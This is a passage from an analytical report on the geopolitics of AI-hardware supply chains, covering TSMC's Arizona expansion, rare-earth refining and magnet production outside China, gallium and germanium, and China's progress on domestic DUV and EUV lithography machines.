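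It is harder to say how much of this the act caused. The study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that the United States would attract 28% of the world's spending on chip plants from 2024 to 2032, compared with 9% without the act. The association represents companies that receive the subsidies, so the 9% may be too low. A 2026 working paper described by the Congressional Research Service provides better evidence. It found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of the subsidies as early as June 2021. But TSMC's largest expansions came later, during the AI boom, and the company attributes them mainly to demand from American customers.

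The newest processes have stayed in Taiwan. TSMC started volume production of 2 nm chips there in the fourth quarter of 2025, and its third Arizona fab is due to make them by the end of the decade, about four years later. The lag for 3 nm will be nearly five years. TSMC's next generation, A14, is due in Taiwan in 2028 and has no announced date in Arizona. Wei says a new process needs close contact with the research staff who developed it, so TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for new processes. The planned research centre in Arizona could weaken this argument, but probably not for many years.

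A fab two or three years behind the frontier can still make very good AI processors. Blackwell, for example, went into mass production on a 4 nm process about two years after TSMC began making 3 nm chips. Arizona's more immediate problem is that it makes too few AI processors.

Production in Arizona is also more expensive. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. If, for illustration, those fabs brought in 10% of its revenue, a 2-point loss would imply a margin about 20 points below Taiwan's and production costs roughly 60% higher for the same sales. Some of that gap comes from starting up new plants. Taiwan News reported that the profit of TSMC's American subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third.

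AI companies can easily afford the extra cost of American-made chips. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than similar chips from Taiwan. If a $20,000 wafer yields 25 processors, the silicon in each costs $800, and a 20% premium adds $160 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The premium matters more to makers of cheap phones and cars, so if AI demand fell, they would have less reason than AI companies to keep an American fab busy.

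A shortage of workers could limit the expansion even if funding continues. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) argue in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that fabs can't operate at scale without a steady supply of workers with specialised skills and cleanroom experience.

TSMC is still building more in Taiwan than abroad. In October 2026 Wei said that the company would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six overseas. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he told an analyst that the schedule for its $265 billion investment in Arizona would depend on the market. A slump in AI spending could therefore delay the later American fabs and much of the protection that the United States expects to have by the early 2030s.

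## Rare-earth processing outside China

China holds the chokepoint in rare earths, and the coalition is the target. For example, the tools in a new American fab contain precision motors, and the strongest magnets for those motors come almost entirely from China. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Rare Earth Elements* estimates that in 2024 China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and made 94% of sintered magnets, the strongest type. The magnet rare earths are two light elements, neodymium and praseodymium, and two heavy ones, dysprosium and terbium. They make up about half of the rare-earth market by weight and 96% of its value, which is only about $6.4 billion a year.

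### From ore to magnet

| Step | What happens | Main obstacle outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Miners dig up hard rock, or wash rare earths out of clay with a salt solution | New projects take about eight years |
| Concentration | Crushing, flotation and magnetic sorting remove most of the waste rock (clay skips this step) | Energy use, radioactive tailings |
| Leaching | Chemicals dissolve the concentrate, and operators recover a mixed rare-earth compound | Costly chemicals, waste disposal |
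| Separation | Solvents split the mixture into oxides of single elements | Many stages, scarce know-how |
| Metal | Electrolysis in molten salt, or a reaction in a vacuum furnace, turns oxide into metal | Few plants, closely held designs |
| Alloy | Casting machines turn the metal, iron and boron into flakes, which mills grind to powder | Few makers of casting machines |
| Magnet | Presses align the powder in a magnetic field, and furnaces fuse it into blocks for cutting and coating | Expensive presses, skills that take practice |

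Separation is the hardest chemical step. Operators dissolve the mixed rare earths in acid and stir the solution with an oily solvent. Each element moves into the solvent to a slightly different degree, so once the liquids settle into layers, the solvent holds a little more of one element and the acid a little more of its neighbour. One pass separates the elements very little, and the plant repeats the step by sending the two liquids in opposite directions through a long row of tanks.

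The minimum number of stages that can split two elements is

N = ln(R₁ × R₂) / ln(β)

Here β is the factor by which a single stage favours one element over the other, and R₁ and R₂ are the ratios of wanted to unwanted element in the two products. If both products have to be 99.9% pure, each ratio is about 1,000. With a β of 1.5, a plausible value for neighbouring rare earths, the minimum number of stages, N, is 34. This minimum is for an idealised plant that recirculates all its liquid and draws off no product. A working plant needs several times as many stages, plus another row of tanks for each additional element it separates.

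Heavy rare earths are even harder to separate than light ones, and the IEA reports that the process can take up to 40 times as many stages. A refinery that processes light ore can sell neodymium and praseodymium together because magnet makers use them as a mixture. Dysprosium and terbium usually make up a small part of the ore and are mixed with several other heavy elements that have nearly the same chemistry, so the refinery has to remove each of those too. Operators outside China also lack good data on how ores from new mines divide between the liquids used for separation. They have to learn by running the plant, where a wrong setting in one tank can spoil the output of many others.

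A new refinery for heavy rare earths also needs ore. China and Myanmar together mine about 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, mostly from clay. Brazil, Malaysia and Laos have similar deposits, but a refinery outside China has to compete with Chinese refineries for their ore.

Magnet factories use simpler chemistry, but their equipment is hard to obtain outside China. The IEA finds that equipment for making metal, alloy and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China as inside it, and often takes two to three times as long to deliver. Only one company outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a process that coats magnets with heavy rare earths. China also restricts exports of much of this equipment and the related know-how.

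### Where AI hardware uses these materials

| Material | Main uses in AI hardware and chipmaking |
|---|---|
| Neodymium, praseodymium | Magnets in server fans, hard drives and cooling pumps, and in the motors that position wafers |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets, used much more in cars, wind turbines and weapons |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines |
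| Cerium | Powders for polishing wafers |
| Erbium | Signal amplifiers in optical-fibre networks |
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power converters, and a minor ingredient of some magnets |
| Germanium | Optical fibre and some high-speed chips |

AI processors contain hardly any rare earths. The exposure comes from the equipment around them, and the quantities are small. According to the IEA, China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, enough for 6,700 AI data centres, or about 8.5 tonnes each. The IEA doesn't say how large these data centres are, so the figure is only a guide. If the world outside China built 100 of them a year, it would need 850 tonnes of magnets, or 1.5% of China's 2025 exports.

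Factories outside China could supply enough magnets for 100 data centres today. The IEA's figures imply that these factories make roughly 18,000 tonnes a year, of which the data centres would take about 5%. AI companies could also outbid almost anyone. At an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, the 8.5 tonnes of magnets in each data centre would cost $850,000. A tenfold price rise would add less than $8 million to a project that may cost billions.

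Carmakers would suffer first. They build tens of millions of vehicles a year, and a conventional car contains a little under a kilogram of magnets and an electric car about three. Weapons need much less material, but they depend more on samarium and the heavy rare earths, which are harder to get outside China. Fans and hard drives run much cooler than car motors, so their magnets usually need little dysprosium or terbium.

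IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would have been at risk if China had fully applied the export controls it announced in October 2025 and refused licences. Cars account for over $3 trillion of that, defence for almost $600 billion and data-centre servers for over $350 billion. But IEA counts the full sale price of every product that contains the affected magnets. This is close to the short-run loss in Elliott and Jackson's model, assuming no stocks and no reallocation of magnets from cheap cars to expensive servers. The data-centre figure is therefore probably much too high if governments manage a cutoff competently.

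A cutoff could still hurt AI. Many companies don't know which of their parts contain rare earths, and a missing fan can delay a server as much as a missing processor can. China could also withhold the finished fans and drives that its factories make for servers. Yttrium may be the weakest point in chipmaking, because its market is so small that a modest change in demand moves the price a lot. The IEA reports that yttrium prices rose sharply after China began to control exports.

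Investors seem to regard chip companies as exposed to rare-earth supply disruptions. In *Chokepoint*, Ostry (2026) used Reuters articles to identify 29 events between 2021 and 2025 that affected rare-earth supply, then followed the share prices of over 5,800 companies. Ninety days after bad supply news, the share prices of companies in industries that use rare earths had risen about 2 percentage points less than those of other companies. The effect was strongest for batteries, semiconductors and motor vehicles. But the events include China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium and a Chinese trade investigation into American chips, so the result for semiconductors may have little to do with rare earths.

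Rare-earth stocks vary widely. When China began licensing exports in April 2025, shipments fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers, whose stocks evidently covered weeks or a few months, had to cut production or temporarily close lines. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, and that the US defence stockpile could sustain some weapons production for several months. There are no good public figures for server makers.

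Stockpiling rare earths would be cheap. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering one year of all other countries' imports from China would cost a little over $2.5 billion to buy. Storing and financing the magnets, the most expensive part, would cost about $180 million a year. But magnets are hard to stockpile because they come in thousands of shapes and grades, so AI companies would do better to store spare fans and drives. A cutoff wouldn't stop their existing servers, because the moving parts last for years.

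### The controls in force in December 2026

China still requires licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium, along with magnets that contain them. Exporters need approval case by case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has suspended its broader October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspended controls would add five elements and cover foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths.

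China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Sales to American military users are still banned. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses.

China doesn't require export licenses for neodymium or praseodymium, so AI companies can still buy most of the magnets they need. China could add the two elements to its licensing list at short notice, as it did with others in 2025.

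### What plants outside China can produce

The table covers regions outside China and Myanmar. Its percentages show output as a share of those regions' demand for magnet rare earths, which is about 40,000 tonnes a year and should reach about 60,000 by 2035.

| Step | Output, early 2026 | Share of demand, early 2026 | Share in 2035 if only existing producers expand | Share in 2035 if all announced projects succeed |
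|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 18,000 tonnes | 45% | About 50% | Over 80% |
| Refining | About 8,000 tonnes | 20% | 25% | Up to two-thirds |
| Magnets | About 5,600 tonnes of rare-earth content | 14% | Well below 20% | About 30% |

The early-2026 percentages and the column after them come from the IEA, and the tonnages and the last column are calculated from its figures for demand and planned output. Plants that opened later in 2026 are unlikely to have changed these figures much. Mining is furthest ahead and magnet-making furthest behind, even though companies have announced about 14 new magnet factories. Without more magnet factories, new refineries outside China may have to sell part of their oxide to Chinese magnet makers.

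The refining figure also combines light and heavy rare earths, despite a large difference between them. Lynas has separated light rare earths in Malaysia for more than a decade but began producing dysprosium and terbium there only in 2025.

### From announcement to full output

As with fabs, announcements can run years ahead of full output.

| Company | Product | Position in late 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
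| Lynas | Light and heavy oxides | Selling light oxides in volume, heavy oxides in small amounts | 17,200 more tonnes of refining a year in Malaysia by 2035 |
| MP Materials | Light oxides, magnets | Mine and refinery running, first magnet plant open since 2025 | Heavy separation, a second magnet plant |
| Energy Fuels | Terbium oxide | Qualified by a Japanese magnet maker | Larger volumes |
| Solvay | Light oxides, samarium | Restarted in France, samarium added in 2026 | 2,000 more tonnes a year by 2035 |
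| Carester | Heavy oxides, recycling | Plant in France due to open in late 2026 | Expansion |
| Iluka | Light and heavy oxides | Refinery in Australia not yet running | 13,500 tonnes a year by 2035 |
| Phoenix Tailings | Rare-earth metals | A few hundred kilograms of samarium a year in August | 120 tonnes a year in 2027 or 2028 |
| Cyclic Materials | Recycled rare earths | Plant in Arizona opened in September | Commercial shipments |

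The figures for planned refining by Lynas, Solvay and Iluka are IEA estimates, and they cover all rare earths, including the cheap ones that magnets don't need.

Phoenix Tailings, an American company that makes rare-earth metals from mining waste and old magnets, shows how far output can lag behind plans. The US defence industry needs 50 to 100 tonnes of samarium a year, and the company could make about 200 kilograms, according to AsiaOne's *US companies are stepping up to cut reliance on China* (2026). It expected to reach five tonnes within three months. A $500 million Pentagon loan will help pay for a new factory, which should take up to a year and a half to build. If it keeps to this schedule, Phoenix Tailings will have gone from making almost nothing to exceeding the whole defence requirement in about two years. The company has an incentive to sound optimistic, but such rapid growth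 is possible because the quantities are so small.

Energy Fuels produces terbium oxide at a uranium mill in Utah. *US rare earths producer Energy Fuels' terbium meets Japanese magnet maker qualification* (Arnoldi, 2026) reported in August that the oxide had met all the requirements of one of the world's largest magnet manufacturers, a stage many newcomers haven't reached. The manufacturer can now use the oxide, but its approval doesn't show how much the mill can make.

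Carester may add more heavy rare-earth capacity than any other newcomer. It aims to produce about 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year at its plant in Lacq, in south-western France, or roughly 15% of world output. The French state is contributing a €106 million grant. Mining Weekly's *USA Rare Earth seals deal to buy stake in French processor Carester* (July 2026) reported that the plant was due to open later that year and that USA Rare Earth's money would fund an expansion. Even if the plant opens on time, tuning the separation stages and qualifying the products will probably take a year or more.

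Magnet output is also likely to fall short of announced capacity. MP Materials, which now owns the Mountain Pass mine, has announced capacity for 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year at two plants, but the IEA expects them to make 7,000 tonnes in 2035. The Pentagon has offered Lynas $288 million for a separation plant in Texas, but the IEA still lists Lynas's American refinery as unbuilt.

Recycling will help only slowly. Cyclic Materials' Arizona plant can process 25,000 tonnes of discarded parts a year (Arnoldi, 2026, *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*), but most of that weight is steel, copper and plastic. Factory scrap is a richer source and provides about three-quarters of recycled rare earths today, but most of it is in China because the magnet factories are there. The IEA expects old electric-car motors outside China to yield about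 4,000 tonnes a year by 2040, a tenth of current demand.

### How low prices close new plants, and what governments offer

A refinery outside China usually starts with higher costs. IEA finds that leaching costs 2.5 to 10 times as much as in China, because energy, chemicals and waste disposal are more expensive. The refinery also has to process large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which earn very little. The market is small too. One new plant producing 5,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year would add supply equal to more than a tenth of demand outside China, so a few successful newcomers could cause a glut.

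Low prices can ruin China's competitors even if China doesn't cut them deliberately. Chinese producers are larger and sell to magnet makers nearby, so they can survive at prices that would bankrupt a new American or Australian company, as happened to Molycorp in 2015. Banks know this and hesitate to lend. New plants are also hard to finance because customers want proof that the product works before they sign a long contract, while the developer needs the contract to pay for the plant.

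A price floor protects the producer from that risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, when the market price was around $60. At that market price the government pays the other $50, which would cost $250 million a year for a plant that makes 5,000 tonnes a year. Under a related arrangement, the contract for difference, the producer also hands back the surplus when the market price exceeds the agreed one. Paying $50 a kilogram on all 40,000 tonnes that the world outside China uses would cost $2 billion a year, which is not much for governments that fear losses in the trillions.

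Manufacturers can still buy cheaper magnets from China despite a price floor, so the Pentagon also promised that all the output of MP's second magnet plant would have a buyer for ten years. It also agreed to buy a stake of about 15% in the company. Other governments have mostly used loans. Australia has lent Iluka A$1.65 billion for its refinery, and Japan has provided Lynas with about A$200 million in loans and equity. Governments can also require companies to buy from outside China. AsiaOne reports that the United States is tightening rules against Chinese minerals in weapons, and that one American magnet maker now pays more for samarium from Solvay.

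These policies have weaknesses. A guarantee for one company can leave its unsubsidised rivals more exposed in a glut, because the protected company can keep producing. A ten-year promise also has to last through several elections. The pressure on producers has eased for now. *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026) reports that Lynas earned record average prices for its oxides, and the IEA found that magnets from outside China kept selling at a premium after Chinese exports recovered in 2025. The policies will face a harder test if China relaxes its controls and the premium disappears.

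### Gallium and germanium

Companies extract gallium from the liquid that alumina refineries use to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium mainly from zinc refining and coal ash. Nobody opens a mine for either metal, so a high price can't raise supply much beyond what existing refineries could recover. But refineries waste much of their gallium, and a company can add an extraction unit without waiting eight years for a mine.

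Gallium is used in such small quantities that extraction units at a handful of large alumina refineries could supply everyone outside China. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium a tonne, so a refinery that processes 5 million tonnes of bauxite a year handles about 250 tonnes of gallium. If it recovers 40%, it produces 100 tonnes. World output is under 1,000 tonnes a year, nearly all of it Chinese. In October 2025 the United States and Australia announced support for a plant in Western Australia that would produce about 100 tonnes a year.

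The main obstacle is that gallium earns an aluminium company very little compared with its main product, so the company has no strong reason to build a gallium unit unless a government or a large customer pays. Purity is another difficulty, because chipmakers need extremely pure gallium. The IEA lists semiconductor-grade gallium among the products for which equipment and expertise are limited outside the dominant supplier, though some companies in Japan, Europe and North America already purify it.

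Germanium starts from a better position than gallium because Canada and Belgium already produce some, but any one refinery has less untapped material. With government money, producing enough gallium for the most important uses would take an estimated two to four years, and enough germanium perhaps two to five. Both should be quicker to replace than heavy rare earths, which need new ore as well as long rows of separation tanks.

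### How many years replacement would take

By the earlier formula, China's leverage would halve in refining once refineries elsewhere met 45% of demand outside China, up from 20%, and in magnets once magnet makers elsewhere met 37%, up from 14%. If output grows steadily to the totals companies have announced for 2035, refining would reach its target share in about six years and magnet-making in about twelve. If only existing producers expand, neither would reach it by 2035.

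Those are peacetime plans. A complete cutoff would bring more money and lead governments to suspend many rules. The next table gives rough estimates of how long plants outside China would need after such a cutoff to meet half of normal demand there. These estimates are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Product | Optimistic | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Light rare-earth oxides | 3 years | 7 years |
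| Heavy rare-earth oxides | 5 years | More than 10 years |
| Magnets | 4 years | 10 years |

Camba makes the optimists' case that each cutoff weakens the supplier's leverage, because higher prices bring in governments and investors. Western companies developed the main separation methods decades ago, and the United States, Australia and Brazil have plenty of ore. Camba compares the task with the American synthetic-rubber programme of the 1940s and the rapid development of Covid vaccines. Those cases show that governments can build plants very quickly when they stop worrying about cost.

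Camba also argues that a ban would hurt China's own manufacturers by raising prices at home. This is less convincing, because an export ban should leave more material in China. In 2025, buyers outside China paid the premium.

Sceptics have the better argument on heavy rare earths, and Camba accepts that these will take longer. A new refinery has to find clay ore outside China and Myanmar and then train people who have never run so many stages. With enough money, several refineries could be built at once, but their operators would still lack ten years of practice. Users could shorten the wait by needing less of these elements. After April 2025, many magnet makers began to replace the restricted elements with holmium, another heavy rare earth, until China added holmium to its October list.

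The optimistic estimate is probably closer for light rare earths, because Lynas and MP Materials already run large plants and can expand them with the same staff and methods. Magnets are the most uncertain of the three. One factory can open within two or three years, but dozens would need presses, furnaces and casting machines from the same few suppliers. The sceptical estimate becomes more likely if governments wait for a cutoff before ordering the machines.

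## China's progress on its own lithography machines

In lithography, the coalition again holds the chokepoint and China is the target. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Dutch rules also limit its sales of immersion DUV machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. A Shanghai company has started making immersion machines, and engineers in Shenzhen have built an EUV prototype. The Chinese machines will weaken the coalition's leverage only when they can print good chips in volume. ASML's EUV machines reached that stage 13 years after the first prototypes.

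### What a lithography machine has to do

A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern from a master copy, called a mask, onto a wafer. A moving stage positions one patch of the wafer after another under the light. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes how well ASML's EUV machines worked when chipmakers began to use them in volume.

| Part or measure | What it has to achieve | ASML's EUV machines, 2018–2019 |
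|---|---|---|
| Light source | Enough power to expose each patch quickly, with the same dose every time | 250 watts, with 99.9% of exposures getting the right dose |
| Optics | Sharp, undistorted lines | Lines 13 nm wide |
| Stages | Fast and exact movement | At least 125 wafers an hour |
| Overlay accuracy | Each layer lands squarely on the one below | Within about 2 nm |
| Uptime | Work day and night with few stops | Source ready more than 85% of the time |
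| Cleanliness | No dust on the mask | About one new particle per 10,000 wafers |

The light source is especially hard to build for EUV. A nozzle releases droplets of molten tin about 0.03 millimetres across. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Tin from the plasma would soon coat the nearest mirror, so hydrogen flows past the mirror to slow the tin and carry it away.

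The power of the source is proportional to

laser power × conversion efficiency × (1 − reserve)

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. The reserve is the power that engineers hold back to keep the dose steady.

A prototype can do all of this and still be nearly useless to a fab. A machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour and works 85% of the time exposes about 2,550 wafers a day. ASML's first EUV prototypes exposed about four wafers an hour. At that speed, a machine that works 30% of the time exposes about 29 wafers a day. Errors also build up from layer to layer. If a chip needs 60 exposures and each one spoils 1% of the chips, about 55% survive. If each exposure spoils 5%, fewer than 5% survive.

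### How long ASML took

| Year | Milestone in EUV |
|---|---|
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | It ships prototypes to research centres in Belgium and the United States |
| 2008 | The American centre makes the first full-size test chips |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | It ships the first production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with chips made using EUV |
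| 2020 | ASML ships its 100th EUV machine |

These dates come mainly from *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an account published by ASML. Reuters reported that ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but Hofman writes that a small team only began work on one that year. Hofman's later date for the prototype makes ASML look faster, so it is the more cautious benchmark for judging China's progress.

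The longest delay came after the machine basically worked. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had predicted volume production in 2006, but the company struggled for years to raise the light source's power to 250 watts, the level at which EUV became affordable for its customers. Meanwhile, chipmakers had to improve the masks, the light-sensitive film and their design software, and each change affected the others. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the research and bought stakes in ASML.

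Much of the learning about EUV machines required exposing large numbers of wafers. According to Fomenkov's slides, by late 2019 the machines had exposed more wafers in less than two years than in the previous seven years combined. A country with one laboratory prototype can't learn at that rate.

Immersion DUV is an easier target because it uses lenses and an ordinary laser. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004. Chipmakers used the technology for less advanced chips for years before TSMC began using it to make 7 nm chips commercially in 2018.

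### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

Immersion DUV lithography uses 193 nm light, and its best optics have a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, the Rayleigh criterion gives a smallest printable line of about 43 nm. For EUV lithography, which uses 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, it gives about 12 nm.

A fab without EUV can print finer patterns by splitting a layer between two or more masks. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the lines in between. Alternatively, it can deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. Every extra exposure adds steps and defects, and has to line up with the ones before it.

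SMIC uses this method on imported machines. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with its newest process, N+3, which follows its 7 nm generation. TechInsights took the chip apart, and its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC can make it at production quality. But the firm expects low yields for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger.

SMIC doesn't publish its yield for N+3. The earlier defect formula implies that an AI chip with six times the area of a phone chip has a yield equal to the phone chip's yield raised to the sixth power. If 80% of the phone chips work, 26% of the AI chips do. If half of the phone chips work, fewer than 2% of the AI chips do. Spare circuits raise these yields, but a process that is good enough for phone chips can still be very expensive for AI chips.

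SMIC doesn't publish its wafer capacity for advanced processes either. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* says SMIC is expanding plants in Beijing for 7 nm and 14 nm chips. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) reports that Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, may join SMIC in making 7 nm chips.

An immersion machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time would make about 115,000 exposures a month. If each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, which is plausible, one machine could support roughly 2,900 wafers a month.

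### The stock of imported machines

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines rather than a domestic breakthrough.

China may be able to expand production at its most advanced processes without more imports or better domestic machines, although AI Futures Project argues that it can't. If 60 of the 180 machines were suitable and worked only on 7 nm chips, they could support about 170,000 wafers a month, far more than SMIC probably makes. China would need matching tools for the other steps, and it would have to give up many of the older chips and memory chips that those machines now print. A government might well accept the lost production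 in an emergency.

China can still buy some immersion machines. ASML is allowed to sell the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 model that can make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures, to Chinese fabs that the rules don't exclude. China's share of ASML's system sales was 41% in 2024. It fell to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

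The installed machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines. The fabs could also take some machines apart to repair others. These measures would probably keep many of the machines running for years, but with more stoppages and less accurate alignment between chip layers, which would hurt the most advanced chips first. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing at five leading Chinese companies as well as sales to them.

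The machines also need light-sensitive film. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the film for the main types of DUV machine. Japan is the leading supplier, so it could stop a Chinese lithography line even if the machine were entirely Chinese.

### China's immersion DUV machines

Chinese production of immersion machines became publicly known in July 2026. The technology publication The Information reported that a state-backed company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. The company took in teams from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company,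 and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

The evidence for ASML's output is much firmer than for Aishengna's. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and 129 in 2024, and Financial News (2026) gives the same figure for 2025. The Chinese figure of five is planned output for 2026 and comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' own source confirmed that production had begun but said the machines needed more testing. If both figures are right, Aishengna will make about 4% as many immersion machines in 2026 as ASML shipped in 2025.

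No one has published the Chinese machine's speed or overlay accuracy. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. The Chinese machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multiple exposures. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design behind it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which entered the market in 2008 or 2009. SMIC began testing the Yuliangsheng design in 2025.

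The first machines are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will test them on their production lines. JP Morgan analysts warned that building a handful of machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

If the 20 machines planned for 2027 matched the ones in the earlier calculation, they could support about 58,000 7 nm wafers a month. At half the speed and half the uptime, they could support about 14,000. Both estimates assume the machines' overlay is good enough for 7 nm, which is doubtful so soon. At first, the machines will probably be most useful for coarser layers and older chips, which would free ASML machines for finer work.

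The supply of parts also constrains production. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers have limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. The coalition could therefore slow the programme by withholding components, at least until Chinese companies learn to make them.

Chinese lithography announcements warrant caution. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but no fab is known to have used it. AI Futures Project says SMEE's older 90 nm machine has had hardly any commercial success, though Tom's Hardware describes it as in mass production. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, six times as coarse as ASML's best. The July report is more credible than earlier claims because it names customers and a production plan, but good wafers from a customer's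 production line would be better evidence.

Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's machines have higher yields and faster output. China now requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware expects the rule to guarantee customers for the new machines. But a fab could meet much of the requirement with Chinese etching and deposition tools and keep buying lithography machines from ASML while it can.

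### China's EUV projects

The most advanced Chinese EUV machine known to outsiders is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

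The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those from the German company Zeiss, which take months to make. The team has salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The prototype therefore shows that China has people who understand how an EUV machine works, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese companies can make the parts. About 100 recent graduates work on that problem by taking components apart and putting them back together.

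AI Futures Project compares China's prototype to those ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. This comparison may overstate China's progress, because one of ASML's prototypes had made test chips by 2008.

Other Chinese teams are working on the light source. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company says that 90% of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away.

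| EUV light source | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASML prototype, 2006 | About 8 watts | Research |
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | 15 watts | Prototype |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 watts | Laboratory |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 watts | Volume production |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 watts | Its strongest industrial source |
| ASML, 2026 | 1,000 watts | Demonstration |

*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives the latest ASML figures. ASML's 250-watt machines exposed 125 wafers an hour, so by simple proportion a 15-watt source would allow about eight. TrendForce reports that ASML's customers now expose roughly 220 wafers an hour and expect to reach 330 by the end of the decade. A Chinese machine that matched ASML's 2019 performance in the 2030s could make advanced chips, but each wafer would cost more.

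The source at Harbin is more powerful but makes its plasma with an electrical discharge. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* accepts that this approach is simpler and cheaper for inspecting chips but argues that it would be far more expensive for printing them. A research centre in Belgium received a lithography machine with a discharge source in 2011, but ASML chose the laser method for its production machines.

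Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, leads a team in Shanghai whose light source uses a solid-state laser. Tom's Hardware gives its conversion efficiency as 3.42%, compared with about 5.5% for a commercially viable source, so it needs about 60% more laser power to produce the same amount of light. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but this is still an academic project.

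*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggests that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need results to show their funders. South Korean chipmakers compete with Chinese ones, so the experts may not be entirely neutral, but the 15-watt figure supports their doubts.

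### Why etching and deposition tools advanced faster

Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measuring tools and 18% for lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or packaging.

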